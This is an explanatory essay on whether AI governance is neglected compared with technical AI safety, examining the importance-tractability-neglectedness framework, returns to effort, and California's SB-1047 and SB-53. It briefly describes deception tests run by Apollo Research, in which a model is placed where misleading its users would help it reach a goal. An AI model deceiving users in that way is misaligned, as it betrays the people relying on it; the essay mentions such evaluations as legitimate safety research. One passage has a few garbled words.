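# Is AI governance neglected? How attention to it is measured and disputed

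## What do "AI governance" and "neglected" mean here?

AI governance is the work of studying and creating the laws, institutions, standards, agreements and company policies that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves, to make them behave safely or test whether they do. Many people in both fields worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and for years some of them have said that governance work is neglected.

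Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped to found the field, made an early version of the claim that AI governance is neglected. Dafoe (2018) called scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible" in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford. Dafoe (2020) described the field as "relatively neglected" in an essay, also titled *AI Governance*, on how such research might do good. Much of the later argument depends on what the field is compared with.

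The 2018 agenda also made the usual distinction between safety research, on how to build AI systems, and governance research, on the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them. According to Dafoe, governance work tries to make it more likely that the people in charge of advanced AI have good goals and incentives, and enough time, training and support to act on them.

Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, distinguishes a descriptive use of the term "AI governance" from a normative one. The descriptive use covers whatever policies, norms, laws and institutions shape AI now, including bad ones, while the normative use expresses the aspiration that these lead to good decisions. People who call AI governance neglected mean that the effort to improve it is neglected. They include the work of companies as well as governments,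 since a company's rule about when to delay a product is also governance.

The nonprofit Apollo Research runs experiments on AI models, including tests for deception. In a typical deception test, researchers put a model in a situation where misleading its users would help it reach a goal, then check whether it does so. This is technical AI safety because the researchers are studying the model.

If a legislator wants AI companies to submit to audits, governance includes drafting the requirement and settling which companies it covers, what the auditor may see, who pays, and what happens to a company that fails. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have developed frameworks for outside reviews of whether companies comply, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

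### Four kinds of governance work

Even after an audit requirement is well drafted, several kinds of work remain before an auditor has a workspace and system access, and these tasks call for rather different people.

**Research** is work to find out what the problem is and which policy would help. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, distinguishes research that clarifies the problems, research that identifies options, and work that advances concrete proposals. For audits, that means asking why a company's own assurances might not be enough, then comparing private auditors with government inspectors, then drafting a scheme detailed enough for a legislature to debate.

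**Advocacy** is work to persuade officials or the public to adopt a policy, as distinct from research on which policy is best. *AI safety advocacy*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes several forms: meeting lawmakers and their staff, building coalitions, organising volunteers to call their representatives, and explaining the issue to a general audience. One expert 80,000 Hours consulted would rather see a newcomer meet 50 people in Washington than write 50 pages.

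**Work inside government** means drafting bills, negotiating over them, and turning them into enforceable rules, which is a step that's easy to underrate from outside. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of good ideas.

**Company policy** covers the rules that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) set for themselves, or that others design for them to adopt. It includes who sits on the board and any commitment to let outsiders test a model before release.

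California's recent legislation shows how these fit together, and how an audit requirement can be dropped in the process. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months later and set up a panel to recommend another approach. The panel suggested transparency and whistleblower protections.

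Wiener's office and its advocacy allies started again in January 2025 with SB-53. According to 80,000 Hours, industry fought this bill too, and Wiener's team limited it to the largest companies and dropped the third-party audit requirement to keep it moving. Newsom signed it that September. The law requires frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, so company staff now have to write protocols fit to publish. Anyone who wants outside auditors to check those protocols has to return to advocacy or persuade the companies to agree voluntarily.

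Building institutions is part of all four kinds of work. A researcher can design an auditing body, an advocate can win it a budget, an official can staff it, and a company can give it access to models. Dafoe thought that having the right institutions was plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the extreme risks. That is a strong claim, but even someone who doubts it could agree that a law does little if nobody enforces it.

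An older career review by 80,000 Hours divides the field differently, into six categories, two of which are international coordination and third-party auditing. International coordination fits well enough under government work, but auditing is harder to place because much of it looks like technical safety.

### Small, outnumbered or short-changed

People use "neglected" in three ways, often without saying which:

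- Governance is *small*: few people work on it and little money goes to it, in absolute terms.
- Governance is *outnumbered*: it gets fewer people or less money than technical safety.
- Governance is *short-changed*: it gets less than it deserves.

These senses of "neglected" can give different answers. Suppose 100 people work on governance and 200 on technical safety, and some years later there are 1,000 and 4,000. Governance is much less small, having grown tenfold, but it is more outnumbered, because there are now four technical researchers for each person in governance instead of two. Whether it is short-changed depends on what the 1,000 can achieve and how much another recruit would add, which can't be determined from these figures.

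Even careful organisations switch between the meanings. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists neglectedness among its criteria for choosing causes. The entry in its *Cause Selection* begins with a preference for causes that get less attention from others, which is about how much attention a cause gets. It then asks whether parts of a cause get little support "relative to their importance", which is about whether they get as much as they deserve. Likewise, 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, a career guide, asks how many people and resources a problem already has, and then whether markets, governments or people in general overlook it. The guide does call the amount of resources devoted to a problem the most objective measure of how neglected it is.

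To call governance "short-changed" is to say that it gets less than it deserves, and therefore that it ought to get more. Arguing that it ought to get more because it is neglected in this sense is circular. Governance may well be short-changed, but showing this takes separate evidence, just as showing that a man eats too little takes a scale or a doctor.

80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leaders in AI safety picked advocacy as the field's most under-resourced part relative to its importance. Their answer has some value as informed opinion, but it already takes importance into account. Anyone who treats it as a measurement of neglect and then adds a separate judgement that advocacy is important counts importance twice.

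It's possible to measure desert without going in a circle, if somebody has an independent yardstick. Medicine has one. For the team behind Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria*, which pays for biomedical research, a neglected disease is often one that gets little funding relative to its burden in disability-adjusted life years, a unit that adds up the years of healthy life that people lose to illness and early death. Epidemiologists can estimate that burden without any view about who should get a grant. (Even so, a heavy burden with little funding doesn't prove that more money would help. There may be nothing promising to spend it on.)

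AI governance has no such table, because the catastrophe in question hasn't happened and people disagree enormously about how likely it is. Anyone who claims that governance gets too little attention therefore has to argue from what further work would achieve, and a count of the people working on it can be only part of that argument.

The difference in size between two fields can be counted, but it isn't obviously a problem, since they needn't be the same size. Dafoe points out that governance and technical safety work sometimes substitute for each other: if companies and countries stop racing, safety researchers have an easier job, and better safety techniques make a race less dangerous. To the extent that this holds, it makes sense to spend the next dollar wherever it achieves more, even if one field ends up much larger. But he also describes cases where the two complement each other, as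 when a technical method for verifying what a rival is doing makes an international agreement possible. In those cases, a shortage in one field can hold back the other, so a lopsided ratio is more worrying.

### Who needs to know

The people who care most about this question are deciding where someone should work or where money should go. Many of them compare problems on three factors. *Importance* is how much good solving the whole problem would do. *Tractability*, or solvability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is how few resources already go to the problem.

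Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, according to the *ITN framework* entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. 80,000 Hours later adopted a version with exact definitions, in which the three factors multiply to give the good done by one more person or dollar. In this version, neglectedness refers only to how small the existing effort on a problem is.

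Coefficient Giving investigates a cause before entering it, because doing so means committing for several years and searching for specialist staff. The funder says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has used the three criteria from its earliest days. Other grantmakers have already chosen AI and must decide how to split their budget within it. EA Funds, for instance, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will focus mainly on both technical AI safety and AI governance, so a grant to a policy institute will leave less money for laboratories.

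A computer science graduate who wants to reduce the risk from AI could run experiments on models or advise a Senate committee, and either choice may shape a decade of her life.

These people need different facts, so it would be a mistake to answer them all with one number. A foundation weighing AI governance against malaria wants to know how small the field is. A fund dividing money within AI wants to know whether the split between governance and technical work is right. The graduate wants to know what she herself would add, which depends on her talents and on which jobs exist.

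### Where technical work ends

The border between the fields is blurry, and any such number also depends on where one draws it. The deception test was the example of technical AI safety above, yet 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* lists Apollo Research among places to work in technical governance, alongside METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI models have dangerous capabilities.

Other sources besides the career guide also describe an overlap between technical work and AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this overlap "technical AI governance" and defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Coefficient Giving's call for governance projects includes model evaluations and technical safety standards as examples.

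Laws that require safety testing make the overlap worse. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to check for dangerous capabilities. The companies cooperated voluntarily, but 80,000 Hours remarked that the law might one day require such evaluations. California's SB-1047 would have required safety testing, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require frontier developers to submit new models for testing before deployment. If it passes, a researcher who runs the same test on the same model as the year before could be doing regulatory work.

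Some governance work also requires technical knowledge, which blurs the boundary between the two. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips by banning sales of those above a certain level of performance. Within months, 80,000 Hours recounts, the chipmaker Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to fall under the limit. Revising that limit is governance work, and it requires an understanding of chips.

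These definitions affect any count of people working on AI governance. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) groups policy, governance and advocacy as "non-technical", so a person who designs evaluations for regulators does not fit neatly into either category. Suppose (the figures are invented) that there are 1,000 technical workers and 400 in governance, and that 200 of the technical workers evaluate models. The ratio of technical to governance workers is five to two, but it falls to four to three if the evaluators are counted under governance.

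Definitions of the field also differ in breadth. Dafoe's 2018 agenda kept to extreme risks, while his 2022 chapter proposes a field broad enough to include inequality and the erosion of democracy. A lawyer who works on bias in hiring software belongs only to the broad field. Most claims of neglect concern the narrow field, which makes them easier to support. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. It recommends using one definition throughout. Someone who counts only the specialists in catastrophic risk, but credits them with all the good that well-governed AI would do, has changed the definition between measuring the effort and measuring the benefit.

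## How is neglectedness measured, and when does it mislead?

People usually measure neglectedness by counting the workers or dollars that already go to a problem. They treat a small count as a sign that one more worker or dollar would do a lot of good. The counting is fairly easy, but the conclusion depends on an assumption about how fast returns diminish, and most of the disputes are about that assumption.

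### From a checklist to a formula

The three criteria began as a tool to help a funder search for causes. Karnofsky was then at GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains the motive. Philanthropists seemed to ask the fewest critical questions about which cause to support, yet the team guessed that this choice accounted for most of the variation in how much good they did.

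*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes neglectedness and the funder's other criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness in areas where estimating it directly is too difficult or error-prone. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* still calls them "proximate metrics". A funder can use such proxies without multiplying them together.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave them a mathematical form. He was writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, and he began with a different question: how much is an extra dollar of research worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is? Suppose people have spent *z* dollars on it so far. Cotton-Barratt assumed that one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by *k/z*, where *k* is a constant. If having the solution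 a year sooner is worth *B*, the extra dollar is worth *kB/z*. Here *B* is the importance of the problem, 1/*z* is its neglectedness and *k* is its tractability. He hadn't set out to reproduce the three criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound. (It's modest evidence, since the *z* in the denominator was one of his assumptions.)

The EA Forum credits him with the exact definitions that 80,000 Hours adopted. According to the forum's bibliography, Robert Wiblin published 80,000 Hours' account of them in April 2016.

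At first the organisation scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records the switch to a number: the percentage of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources. With that change, all three factors became ratios:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

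The ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. If *R* people already work on a problem, neglectedness is simply 1/*R*, the fraction by which one more person increases the total. That is 1% in a field of 100 and 0.25% in a field of 400.

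Because the terms cancel, the equation is true whatever the world is like. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic of the framework, points out that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. Measuring all three ratios for the next worker would give the right answer whether returns were falling, steady or rising, but anyone who could do that would already know what the next worker achieves. In practice people count *R* and guess that tractability is roughly the same in the fields they are comparing, and the case for small fields depends on that guess.

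### Why returns might shrink in proportion to size

Suppose tractability doesn't depend on the size of the field, so that going from 10 people to 20 solves as much of the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Then the total good done grows with the natural logarithm of *R*:

total good = *S* ln *R*

*S* combines importance and tractability. The good done by one more person is the slope of this curve:

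marginal impact = *S*/*R*

This is the usual argument for working on neglected problems. Among fields with the same *S*, the effect of an extra person is inversely proportional to the field's size.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that the returns to work in many fields are roughly logarithmic. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one worker-year each, ten that take ten worker-years and ten that take a hundred, all equally valuable. If people solve the easiest first, the first ten take 10 worker-years in total, the next ten take 100, and the last ten take 1,000, so each batch brings the same benefit as the one before for ten times the work. Cotton-Barratt found approximately logarithmic returns whether people tackle the best-value problems first, the easiest first, or all of them in parallel, though returns can fall more slowly in the parallel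 case.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence came mostly from science and industry. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States had stayed roughly level while spending grew exponentially, the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same law in 1978 from the rate of first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt thought the law should also cover lobbying for a range of related policy changes, but he offered no data on this.

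Cotton-Barratt qualifies the law in two ways that matter for AI governance. The law assumes that no single success dwarfs all the others, but an international agreement on advanced AI might. It also tends to fail at the very beginning of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root in young ones, where returns therefore diminished more slowly. Cotton-Barratt says that counting eminent people is a doubtful way to measure progress, but AI governance is a young field, so the square-root relation may suit it better.

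Cotton-Barratt also gave an argument for the guess that tractability is similar across fields. In his model, tractability is about *p*/ln(*y/z*), where *p* is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending grows from its current level *z* to *y*. With an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, tractability is about 0.11. If an even chance takes a ten-thousandfold increase instead, it is about 0.054. Being wrong about the difficulty by a factor of a hundred therefore changes the answer only by a factor of two, because tractability depends on the logarithm of the increase in spending.

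There is no such protection against being wrong about *p*. Cotton-Barratt's example is a perpetual motion machine, which nobody should fund however few people are working on it. Someone convinced that rival governments will never restrain their own AI projects would put *p* for a treaty close to zero, and a shortage of treaty experts shouldn't change her mind.

Measures of neglectedness also differ in what they count. The *z* in Cotton-Barratt's first model is everything spent so far, whereas 80,000 Hours counts the people and money at work now. The choice affects comparisons only between fields that grow at different rates. By his formula, a field that doubles every year has a past total equal to two years' spending at the current rate, while one that grows by 5% a year has a past total of 21. Two fields of equal size today could therefore differ tenfold in accumulated work. A headcount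 makes a fast-growing field look as crowded as an old one, even though its people have had much less time to use up the easy opportunities.

### Four hundred people and one hundred

Suppose one invented field has 400 people, another has 100, and *S* is 1,000 units of good in both. An extra person does 1,000/400 = 2.5 units of good in the larger field and 1,000/100 = 10 in the smaller one, or four times as much.

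Now suppose *S* in the small field is only 250, because its problem matters less or is harder to make progress on. The extra person there does 250/100 = 2.5 units, the same as in the large field.

Or suppose the two fields are equally promising but marginal impact falls with the square root of *R*, as it would in Wagner-Döbler's young fields. The square roots of 400 and 100 are 20 and 10, so the smaller field's advantage is twofold instead of fourfold.

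| Assumption | Extra person in the field of 400 | Extra person in the field of 100 | Advantage of the smaller field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic returns, equal *S* | 2.5 | 10 | fourfold |
| Logarithmic returns, *S* a quarter as large in the smaller field | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Square-root returns, fields equally promising | 2.5 | 5 | twofold |

A lopsided ratio can be correct under the same arithmetic. A group that wants to do the most good should move people between the fields until an extra person would achieve as much in either one. With logarithmic returns, this happens when each field's size is proportional to its *S*, so a four-to-one ratio is correct if the larger field has four times the *S*. With square-root returns, the same ratio is correct if the larger field has only twice the *S*.

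A factor of four is also small by the framework's standards. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. A field with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness and a field with 1,000 gets 6, so a field of 400 gets about 6.8. The organisation treats a difference of three points or less in the total score as a close call, and is reasonably confident only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of a hundred. With everything else equal, a 1.2-point difference in neglectedness would therefore still be a close call.

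The method works better for bigger contrasts. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion a year for global health with less than $100 million for factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000. A gap that large might remain even after a bad error in the other factors. For someone choosing a career, personal fit can easily outweigh a fourfold difference. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

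### What if other funders already know this?

A field may be small because well-informed people looked at it and put their money elsewhere, in which case its small size is evidence against funding it.

To see how this works, split *S* into two parts. Let *q* be how promising a field looks to you, and let *u* be whatever you have failed to see, which may be good or bad. The marginal impact of a field is then

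(*q* + *u*)/*R*

If other funders hand out money without regard to *u*, your best guess for *u* is zero, so the usual reasoning holds and you can rely on *q*/*R*. But if they know something about *u* and share your values, they'll put more money where *u* is high. A small field is then likely to have a low *u*, which is a reason to rate it lower.

Suppose you estimate the value of both fields above at 1,000, but better-informed funders know that the true values are 1,600 for the large field and 400 for the small one. They keep moving money until an extra person does equal good in each, which happens at 400 people in the large field and 100 in the small one, since 1,600/400 and 400/100 are both 4. You would wrongly conclude that an extra person does four times as much good in the small field. For causes with no funding at all, neglect would even be a sign of lower value, because perfect funders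 would leave a cause unfunded only if it were worse than the ones they fund.

Real funders are imperfect, so the strength of the objection depends on whose spending is being compared. That differs between claims about AI governance. Most of the world's money belongs to governments, companies and donors who aren't trying to minimise the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their low spending on preventing one is evidence of their priorities, but only weak evidence about whether prevention works. The objection is therefore weak against the claim that AI governance receives little money compared with other things society pays for.

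It's much stronger against the claim that governance gets too little compared with technical safety. The same few philanthropic funders support both, worry about the same catastrophe in both cases, and have thought about diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy has said that equalising marginal returns was one of two key frameworks for its global health and wellbeing portfolio. If a funder used to thinking this way gives more to technical work, an outsider should hesitate before calling that an oversight.

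I would be a mistake, though, to assume that such funders have succeeded.

ir estimates of what a policy institute achieves are far shakier than estimates of what a malaria net achieves, and they can't turn machine-learning researchers into lawyers by moving a grant. The survey in which AI safety leaders called advocacy under-resourced also suggests that insiders don't think the balance is right.

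### Laws that pass or fail

The reasoning so far depends on each extra person achieving a bit less than the one before. That often seems untrue in politics. A bill with 49 votes out of 100 fails just as surely as one with 10, and the work that wins the last two votes seems to do all the good.

*Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"* makes this case in general terms, arguing that causes aiming at systemic change are likely to have increasing marginal returns once fairly large resources go into them, and that the neglectedness factor contradicts this possibility. *Against neglectedness* has a similar category, "clustered value problems", where work yields little until the last part is done, such as developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease.

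If the threshold is known, the objection is right. Suppose everyone knows that an effective campaign for AI audits needs 450 people. The field of 400 then needs only 50 more, while the field of 100 needs 350, so the next recruit should join the larger field, even though it is less neglected, unless she can bring hundreds of others with her. The search for a COVID vaccine was somewhat similar. At the start nobody had spent anything on it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could never have paid for vaccinating billions of people.

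Usually, however, nobody knows where the threshold is, so expected returns rise gradually instead of jumping at one point. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem that is solved completely once the resources put into it reach a critical amount, and not at all before then. Suppose 100 people work on such a problem, and the number required could be anything from 100 to 10,000, with each doubling in that range equally likely to include it. The chance that adding a 101st person solves the problem is ln(101/100)/ln(100), or about 1 in 460. With 400 people and a range from 400 to 40,000, the chance that one more person solves it is about 1 in 1,850, roughly a quarter as large. So an all-or-nothing problem can still have logarithmic expected returns, and an extra person still adds about four times as much in a field a quarter of the size.

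Elections work in a similar way. A vote either decides the result or doesn't change it, but a campaign can reason about the chance that a vote will be decisive without knowing the final margin. The statistician Andrew Gelman estimates that chance at roughly one in ten million in an American swing state.

Failed political efforts can also influence later legislation. California's governor vetoed SB-1047 but set up a panel whose ideas contributed to SB-53. Anyone who had valued the SB-1047 campaign at zero because the bill didn't become law would have missed that contribution.

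Defenders of the framework argue that diminishing returns are the normal case. They point to scientific research, where each further advance tends to require more scientists, and to studies of lobbying and campaign spending. They also argue that very cheap opportunities must run out. Someone may occasionally save a life for $100, but nobody could spend trillions of dollars at that rate, because there aren't enough lives to save.

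The argument about limits is hard to dispute, but it shows only that returns must fall eventually. The evidence from research is weaker than it looks, because whether returns have diminished depends on whether one cares about percentages or absolute amounts. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each doubling adds so many more transistors that the number added per researcher has risen enormously. A finding that lobbying works best on issues the public ignores doesn't show that the second dollar spent on a given issue achieves less than the first.

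Logarithmic returns are therefore a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows little about a field, but someone with specific information, such as that a committee is one vote short, should use it.

### Too small to function

A different kind of increasing return can occur when a field is just starting. Someone has to find the easy opportunities before anyone can take them. *Against neglectedness* observes that finding them may take a great deal of effort, and that later workers may achieve more because of it. In AI governance, researchers who compare auditing schemes and a Senate adviser who reads their work make each other more useful.

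The formula 1/*R* works worst for fields with few or no people. With nobody in the field, it divides by zero, and with one or two people it produces numbers too large to act on sensibly. 80,000 Hours is therefore reluctant to give very high neglectedness scores. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, it assumes that at least $1 million is already going to a problem, because obscure problems usually have somebody working on them.

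The organisation concedes that returns might increase at very small scales, but it isn't sure, because the first people to work on a problem find out whether it's worth working on, and that information is valuable even when the answer is no. It also thinks increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. A new institute may get little done until it has an operations manager, while the field around it continues as before. A field of 100 people is probably large enough to function, though a three-person speciality within it may not be.

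A related problem arises when a field is short of either money or people. A reader who replied to *Against neglectedness* suggested treating effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent, so that money without people achieves little. He hoped this would capture cases where new funding makes each extra person more valuable, but under logarithmic returns it doesn't. If *F* is funding and *T* is the number of people, total good becomes ½*S* ln *F* + ½*S* ln *T*, and an extra person adds *S*/(2*T*) whatever the budget. New money makes an extra person more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than the logarithm, as square-root returns do. Still, the model implies that a surge of funding into a field isn't by itself a reason for workers to think it has become crowded.

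### Counting one fact three times

The informal version of the framework also makes it easy to count one fact three times by mistake. Suppose that nobody has written a workable scheme for auditing AI companies. An enthusiast scores the problem high on neglectedness because nobody is working on it, high on importance because the companies remain unaudited, and high on tractability because a newcomer could make quick progress where nobody has tried. Each score is sensible on its own, but all three rest on the same lack of workers. If that lack really makes an extra person four times as useful, counting it three times makes that person look 64 times as useful.

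The exact definitions prevent this when people stick to them. Importance covers the whole problem, so it doesn't depend on how many people are working on it. Tractability concerns a *percentage* increase in effort. One recruit is a large percentage increase in a small field, so 1/*R* already reflects the easy opportunities there. Raising the tractability score because of those opportunities counts the same advantage twice. One remedy is to ask how tractable the problem is compared with others that are equally neglected.

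A problem can score too high when work that helps by accident is left out. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few people directly study prevention but biomedical research in general contributes a lot and probably accounts for most of the progress. The organisation counts only the direct effort, then lowers the solvability score on the grounds that other researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches. One could instead count all the useful effort and leave solvability alone. Either method should give about the same answer, but counting only the direct effort without lowering solvability will overrate the problem.

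### Asking why a field is small

80,000 Hours says neglectedness is a good proxy only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. To check this, it suggests asking why markets, governments and other people trying to do good wouldn't solve the problem.

One bad reason for neglect is a difference in values. If you care about some group ten times as much as the average person does, you should expect to find opportunities to help them that are about ten times as good by your values, because others will have passed them up. 80,000 Hours applies this to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. A difference in values is better evidence of good opportunities than low funding alone, because it explains the lack of funding without implying that funders know something you don't.

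Another reason is that rules can be a public good. If a set of rules prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who contributed nothing. A company that pays for such rules gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so companies will spend too little on them. Governments exist partly to fix this, but when the risk crosses borders, each government is also tempted to let the others pay. 80,000 Hours thinks academia is most likely to neglect new fields and those between two disciplines, and AI governance is both.

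These are decent reasons to expect society to underspend on AI governance. They are much weaker reasons to think governance is neglected relative to technical safety, which also protects future generations, benefits people who don't pay for it, and is fairly new. Showing the latter would require a reason that applies only to governance. For example, the people who first worried about AI may have been mostly programmers, who went on to fund and recruit people like themselves.

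Good reasons for smallness exist as well. Few institutes try to prevent ageing, and one explanation is that many scientists think it's too hard.

### Leverage

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) deals more directly with how returns change as more work goes into a problem. According to the EA Forum, it replaces neglectedness with leverage, which measures how much more or less a newcomer achieves because others are already working on the problem. This version also covers problems with constant or increasing returns, whereas the version that uses neglectedness suits problems with diminishing, especially logarithmic, returns.

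A simple ratio illustrates the idea, though it isn't their definition. It divides what the next person would achieve by the average achievement of those already there. If total good grows with the square root of *R*, the ratio is one half, so a newcomer does half as much good as the average worker. If returns are constant, it is 1. If total good grows with the square of *R*, it is 2, and existing work becomes a reason to join. This might happen for a while in a movement where each member makes the others more effective.

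Leverage is more general than 1/*R* but harder to estimate. Anyone can estimate 1/*R* from a list of organisations and their staff, but working out leverage requires knowing how returns change as the field grows, which is what people disagree about. Its main advantage may be that people who use it have to state their assumption about returns openly.

### Estimating the next person's impact directly

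80,000 Hours agrees that, where good data exist, it is sensible to skip the factors and estimate directly what the next person would achieve. Health economists, for example, compare treatments by the years of healthy life they provide per dollar, and people can understand the result without knowing how many others work on malaria.

The organisation says direct estimates are hardest for political advocacy, where circumstances keep shifting; for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take; and for fields with no well-studied interventions. AI governance largely fits this description, but a rough estimate can still be informative. Suppose a foundation could pay two lawyers to draft an audit bill for a year. It would ask how likely such a bill is to pass, how much a better draft would raise that chance, and how much the audits would reduce the risk. All three answers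 would be guesses, but because they concern a particular bill, people who know the legislature could correct them.

*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* argues that comparing causes hardly differs from evaluating particular interventions, since a cause is only as good as the things one can do about it. Some critics conclude that people should drop neglectedness altogether and look at the best opportunities available now. They note that crowded fields often have gaps. American politics is well funded, for instance, but newcomers have still found useful polling and message-testing that established groups weren't doing.

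Neglectedness still affects the direct estimate, because the foundation also has to ask what would happen if it didn't pay the lawyers. If six other groups are already drafting audit bills, a decent draft will probably appear anyway and the money will achieve very little, whereas the bill may depend on that money if nobody else is working on one. For this purpose, neglectedness depends on how many people would otherwise do the same job, which can be zero even in a field of thousands.

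## Why was governance said to be neglected beside technical work?

The comparison with technical work began with a worry that researchers might learn how to build advanced AI safely, but developers might carry on as before. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, interviewed Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage had moved from energy policy to AI policy partly because it seemed more neglected. He thought technical safety had received a lot of attention and produced some successful research, while fewer people were asking how to get developers to act on that research.

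Brundage, Dafoe and 80,000 Hours each made parts of the argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Researchers may find methods for making advanced AI safe, and developers may fail to use them.
2. Competition rewards developers for speed, which tempts them to skimp on safety.
3. No single developer can remove that temptation.
4. The rules and institutions that could remove it take years to build.
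5. Few people are building them.

Therefore an extra person would probably do more good in governance than in technical safety.

The first three premises explain why governance is important, the fourth is about timing, and only the last is about neglect. The first four could all be true even if a hundred thousand experts worked on governance. The conclusion also depends on a premise that people tend to leave out, that governance is roughly as important and as tractable as technical work. If it isn't, governance could be the smaller field and still be the less useful one to work in.

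### Do the premises hold?

How often developers would fail to use a good safety method depends mostly on how much time, money or performance they would lose by using it. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe called safety measures "plausibly time and resource intensive". Brundage thought there might be significant trade-offs between safety and performance, but said nobody knew how large they would be. A method that took few resources and barely reduced performance would probably spread without much help from governance. Even then, if only four out of five companies adopt it, the fifth can still cause a disaster.

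Brundage cited a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which competing developers skimp on safety because they fear losing their lead. He also thought there were reasons to be more optimistic than the model, which covers only certain assumptions. Competition doesn't discourage every kind of safety work. For example, a company has its own reasons to fix a chatbot that ignores instructions, because it is a bad product. The premise that competition reduces safety work is most convincing for precautions that delay a release or make a model less capable, since customers may never notice them.

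The claim that no developer can solve this alone has some support from developers. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. One would expect this from a developer trapped in a race, but also from one that wanted to look responsible without slowing down. A company with a long lead, however, could slow down for a while without losing first place.

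This premise supports coordination, though not necessarily by governments. Brundage noted that a fairly small number of organisations had most of the computing power and talent, so they might agree to be cautious in the later stages of development and to vet each other's safety procedures. He outlined an arrangement in which developers would have to accept safety monitoring to get the latest breakthroughs or computing power. He was wary of rushing governments to take the lead, because they might treat AI as a contest over national security and make the race worse.

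Britain still has no comprehensive AI law after years of consultations, summits and promises from successive governments, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. California was quicker. Newsom signed SB-53 about a year after he vetoed SB-1047, but Wiener's office already had the earlier bill to work from. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expects superhuman capabilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. If lawmakers began drafting a law then and moved at Britain's pace, it would arrive too late.

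In his 2020 essay, Dafoe predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail. His example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, see the danger of an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells couldn't have known, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the negotiators.

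On this view, preparing in advance means preparing people. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from researchers gaining expertise, reputations and contacts, and from training junior staff, rather than from the written answers. He led a group that did such training, so he had an interest in the estimate, and he offered no data for it. Still, it defends the premise about delay against the objection that a legislature can sometimes pass a bill in months, because it takes years to become an expert whom a minister trusts.

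Delay also counts against governance, because extra work on rules achieves less if they are likely to arrive after the systems they were meant for. A long lead time is a reason to start early, but it may be a reason to work on something else for someone who thinks it's already late.

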